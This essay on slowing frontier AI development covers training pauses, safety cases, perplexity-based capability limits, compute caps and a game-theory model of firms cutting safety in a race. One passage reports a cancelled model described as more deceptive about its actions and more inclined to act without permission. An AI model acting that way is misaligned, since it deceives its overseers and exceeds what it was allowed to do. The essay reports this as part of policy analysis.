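In August OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on models intended for release, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). It kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. In September it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, mentions "a real competitive cost" but doesn't give the length of the September pause.

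Anthropic has delayed pre-training of new advanced models by six weeks. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that the company said the decision was unrelated to any safety incidents.

OpenAI also cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, quotes OpenAI's head of safety systems as saying the model was more deceptive about its actions than its predecessor and more inclined to go ahead without permission. But OpenAI hopes to train later models from the same base. Cancelling a release protects customers, though it may do little to delay agents that work on AI research inside the company.

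The pauses show that a leading company can stop for safety reasons to its own disadvantage, but they did little to change which kind of AI is likely to arrive first. If every frontier company lost six weeks, the safe design's chance of coming first would rise only from 16% to 17%. OpenAI used the August pause to secure its research systems and expand monitoring, which adds about 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models. These measures help ordinary safeguards keep up but don't bring a safe-by-design system much closer.

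Longer delays need coordination. Amodei's September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* called for outside evaluators inside the companies, industry agreement on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to having the evaluators, and Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. At the end of November, Amodei proposed legislation on the pace of development. If coordination gained an extra year or two, the chance in the example would rise to 24% or 32%, provided work on the safe design continued at full speed.

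### Making further training depend on evidence

A fixed pause can end before anyone has solved the problem that caused it. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, argues that developers should have to produce a safety case, a form of structured safety documentation, before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) notes that safety-critical industries have long used safety cases. OpenAI calls them an "aspirational north star" and admits that making them as rigorous for AI as for aviation will be hard.

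卜淑情's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* (2026), published by the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, describes the procedure. A second team member looks for holes in the safety case and writes a dissenting report. The training team has to answer the report, and then senior leaders review the case, any one of whom can veto the run. Training also stops automatically if nobody responds to a high-priority alert in time.

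OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that by 18 November the company had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model could advance to the next stage. This process is a real improvement on an informal decision, but everyone with a veto works for the company that wants the model. OpenAI acknowledged that the new requirements slow releases.

Four days later, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed capability limits that every developer would promise not to cross until monitoring had reached an agreed milestone. He wants to base them partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. If p is the probability that the model assigned to each token (a word or part of one) that actually came next,

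log-perplexity = average of −ln p

A lower value means better predictions. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) reports a value of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.76 for a model that began solving open mathematics problems. Assuming natural logarithms, the typical probability assigned to the right token rose from 37% to 47%. OpenAI expects further transformative abilities at 0.68 to 0.70, which corresponds to a probability of about 50%.

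Pachocki himself lists serious weaknesses in the measure. Developers use different test data, and step-by-step reasoning makes models more capable without lowering perplexity. A company could therefore stop lowering perplexity at the limit and still improve its agents through reinforcement learning. OpenAI's figures also come from its private code, so outsiders can't check them.

The 30 November statement adopts the idea and would make the first threshold depend on how well people can monitor a model. This could delay autonomous AI by months or years, depending on how long the monitoring problem takes to solve. It could also create demand for Scientist AI as a new kind of monitor. According to *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric* (2026), Pachocki thinks AI could drive fundamental advances in training as soon as 2027, so an agreement that takes years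 to negotiate may come too late.

The proposal leaves open who would enforce the limits. *Governance of superintelligence* (OpenAI, 2023) had already suggested a cap on how fast capabilities could grow each year and an international agency to inspect the most powerful systems. More than three years later, OpenAI is still asking other companies to agree. However, Mowshowitz reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to form a standards body by early 2027, which would give them a place to start developing such limits.

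### Limiting computing power and forgoing autonomous general AI

Aguirre wants governments to go further and prevent anyone from building AI that combines high autonomy, generality and intelligence. Developers would have to report the computing power they use, and the law would cap it for training and operation. Security features in the chips could help enforce the caps, because only a handful of companies make the specialised hardware.

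A fixed cap on training compute limits capability less as algorithms improve. If the computing power needed for a given capability falls by two-thirds each year, then after two years developers under the cap can build systems that would once have needed nine times as much. To hold capability steady, governments would have to cut the cap by two-thirds every year. They would also have to detect training runs that developers split between sites.

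Even a loose cap could help LawZero, because the frontier companies could no longer get further ahead simply by spending more. But it could block a safe design that needs more computing power than an ordinary model. Aguirre's plan partly addresses this by basing requirements on risk and protecting developers of more limited and controllable systems from the strict liability that would apply to dangerous ones.

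Forgoing autonomous general AI altogether would change the odds most. If a ban held for ten years and safety research continued normally, the safe design in the worked example would have at least a 61% chance of coming first. There is no comparable evidence that the ban would hold. It would need support from the leading AI countries and would have to last even as breaking it became cheaper.

### Why companies cut safety when neither wants to

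Two companies can each prefer that both be careful and still have a reason to cut safety. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this as a race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a level of capability and chooses its level of precautions, s, from 0 to 1. The team with the highest capability minus s wins, and its AI is safe with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

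Suppose two companies have capabilities drawn at random between 0 and 0.5, and each can choose full precautions (s = 1) or reduced ones (s = 0.8). If only one company chooses reduced precautions, its chance of winning rises from 50% to 82%. Building a safe AI first is worth 100 points, while a disaster or a rival's success is worth 0. The table gives the average payoff to company A, then company B.

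| | B takes full precautions | B cuts safety |
|---|---|---|
| **A takes full precautions** | 50, 50 | 18, 66 |
| **A cuts safety** | 66, 18 | 40, 40 |

A gains by cutting safety whatever B does, getting 66 instead of 50 if B keeps safety and 40 instead of 18 if B cuts it. B is in the same position, so both cut safety and get 40 each, when they could have had 50 each by keeping it.

If inspectors catch and punish violations, an expected penalty above 16 points removes the incentive to be the only company that cuts safety. But a company that expects its rival to cut safety will still cut its own unless the expected penalty is above 22 points. If inspectors catch half of all violations, the fine has to be above 44 points. Inspection can also help without fines if each company can see the other cutting safety in time to respond. The choice is then between 50 points each if both maintain safety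 and 40 each if both cut it.

If companies are liable only when a disaster happens, the penalty has to be much harsher. When both companies cut safety, each has a 10% chance of causing a disaster, so damages would have to exceed 220 points to outweigh the 22 points gained. That is more than twice the value of winning, and a company might go bankrupt before paying the full amount. Compulsory insurance, or a safety case that regulators must approve before training, would work better than waiting to sue.

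With a free choice of precautions, the companies in this example would cut them much further. When no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, Armstrong and colleagues calculate the risk of disaster as

P(disaster) = 1 − μ/(e × n)

or zero if μ is at least e × n. Here μ is the highest possible capability, n is the number of teams, and e is their enmity. Enmity is 1 if a rival's success is as bad as a disaster and 0 if a team doesn't care who wins. With two teams and μ at 0.5, the risk is 75% at an enmity of 1 and 50% at an enmity of 0.5. Bengio's suggested treaty, in which countries agree to share the benefits of AI and not use it to dominate others, would help by reducing enmity.

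The model also bears on OpenAI's decision to publish its perplexity figures. Risk is lowest when nobody knows any team's capability, but real companies already have some idea of their own. In the two-team example, publishing both teams' capabilities leaves the risk at 83% when enmity is 1 and lowers it from 78% to 67% when enmity is 0.5. Publishing capabilities therefore helps most between rivals who are already fairly cooperative. The fines depend on evidence about precautions, which perplexity figures don't provide.

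All these percentages come from a very simple model of a race with one winner and one choice of precautions. They show how incentives work, not how likely disaster is.

### Objections to slowing down

The payoff table supports the complaint that a careful company will lose to a careless one. Mowshowitz suggests that companies take turns holding back models. After OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, he wanted Anthropic to withhold its next top models until the end of the year unless a competitor caught up. Taking turns needs no treaty, but it works only while the leading companies can see what the others are doing and no outsider is close behind.

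The objection about China is that an authoritarian state may get powerful AI first if democracies slow down. *The Hopium Wars* quotes an earlier argument by Amodei that a coalition of democracies should scale up quickly, restrict its rivals' access to chips, and then offer other countries a share of the benefits. Tegmark calls this a "suicide race" because neither side knows how to control what it is building. His argument is strong if loss of control is likely, but someone who expects ordinary alignment to work could reasonably see more value in a democratic lead.

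Bengio rejects the China argument on similar grounds, since he thinks neither country is ready to build such AI safely. But he recalls that the United States offered in 1946 to put atomic weapons under international control, and the plan collapsed within a year. That failure is a reason to begin with limits that don't need a full treaty.

Delay also postpones medical and scientific benefits, and people who would have been cured in the meantime may die. Aguirre and Tegmark answer that narrower tools can provide most of these benefits. This is probably true for tasks such as drug discovery, but less clearly true for research that requires an agent to work across many fields. As a rough guide, suppose the benefits would last a century at a constant rate. A one-year delay is then worthwhile if it lowers the chance of losing all of them by more than one percentage point. Someone who cares mainly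 about people alive today would demand a larger reduction.

The White House is an obstacle to any measure that needs American law. In September, Trump vowed never to "stifle" AI (Associated Press, *Trump vows to never ‘stifle’ AI as leading executives urge caution*), and the accord he signed with six technology companies that month is voluntary. Companies can coordinate without him, but they can't fine one another for cutting back on safety.

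### Three workable packages

Companies could start now, without any new law, by assigning AI as much checkable safety research as possible, requiring a safety case before each large training run, and paying for independent guardrails such as LawZero's. If these measures sped up a quarter of the work on a safe design and delayed the frontier by six weeks, the chance in the worked example would rise from 16% to about 25%. The measures depend on managers who are willing to stop a run even when doing so hurts them, and on models whose reasoning people can still monitor.

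A stronger package would add shared capability limits. Outside inspectors would check precautions as well as capabilities, governments would fine violators, and public money would pay for a safe design while the limits were in force. With two extra years and the same help from AI, the safe design's chance of arriving first would be about 41%. This depends on every frontier company joining, on a measure of capability that companies can't evade by using reinforcement learning, and on a change in the US government's position. The planned standards body could write the rules before governments are ready to enforce them.

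The most demanding package, which follows Aguirre, would ban autonomous general AI, tighten caps on computing power every year, and support guaranteed tools in fields such as electricity supply. It gives the safe design the best odds of arriving first, but it depends on agreement between the United States and China, control of the chip supply, and steady funding for safety research during the ban. If that funding stopped, the ban would delay autonomous AI without bringing a safe design closer.
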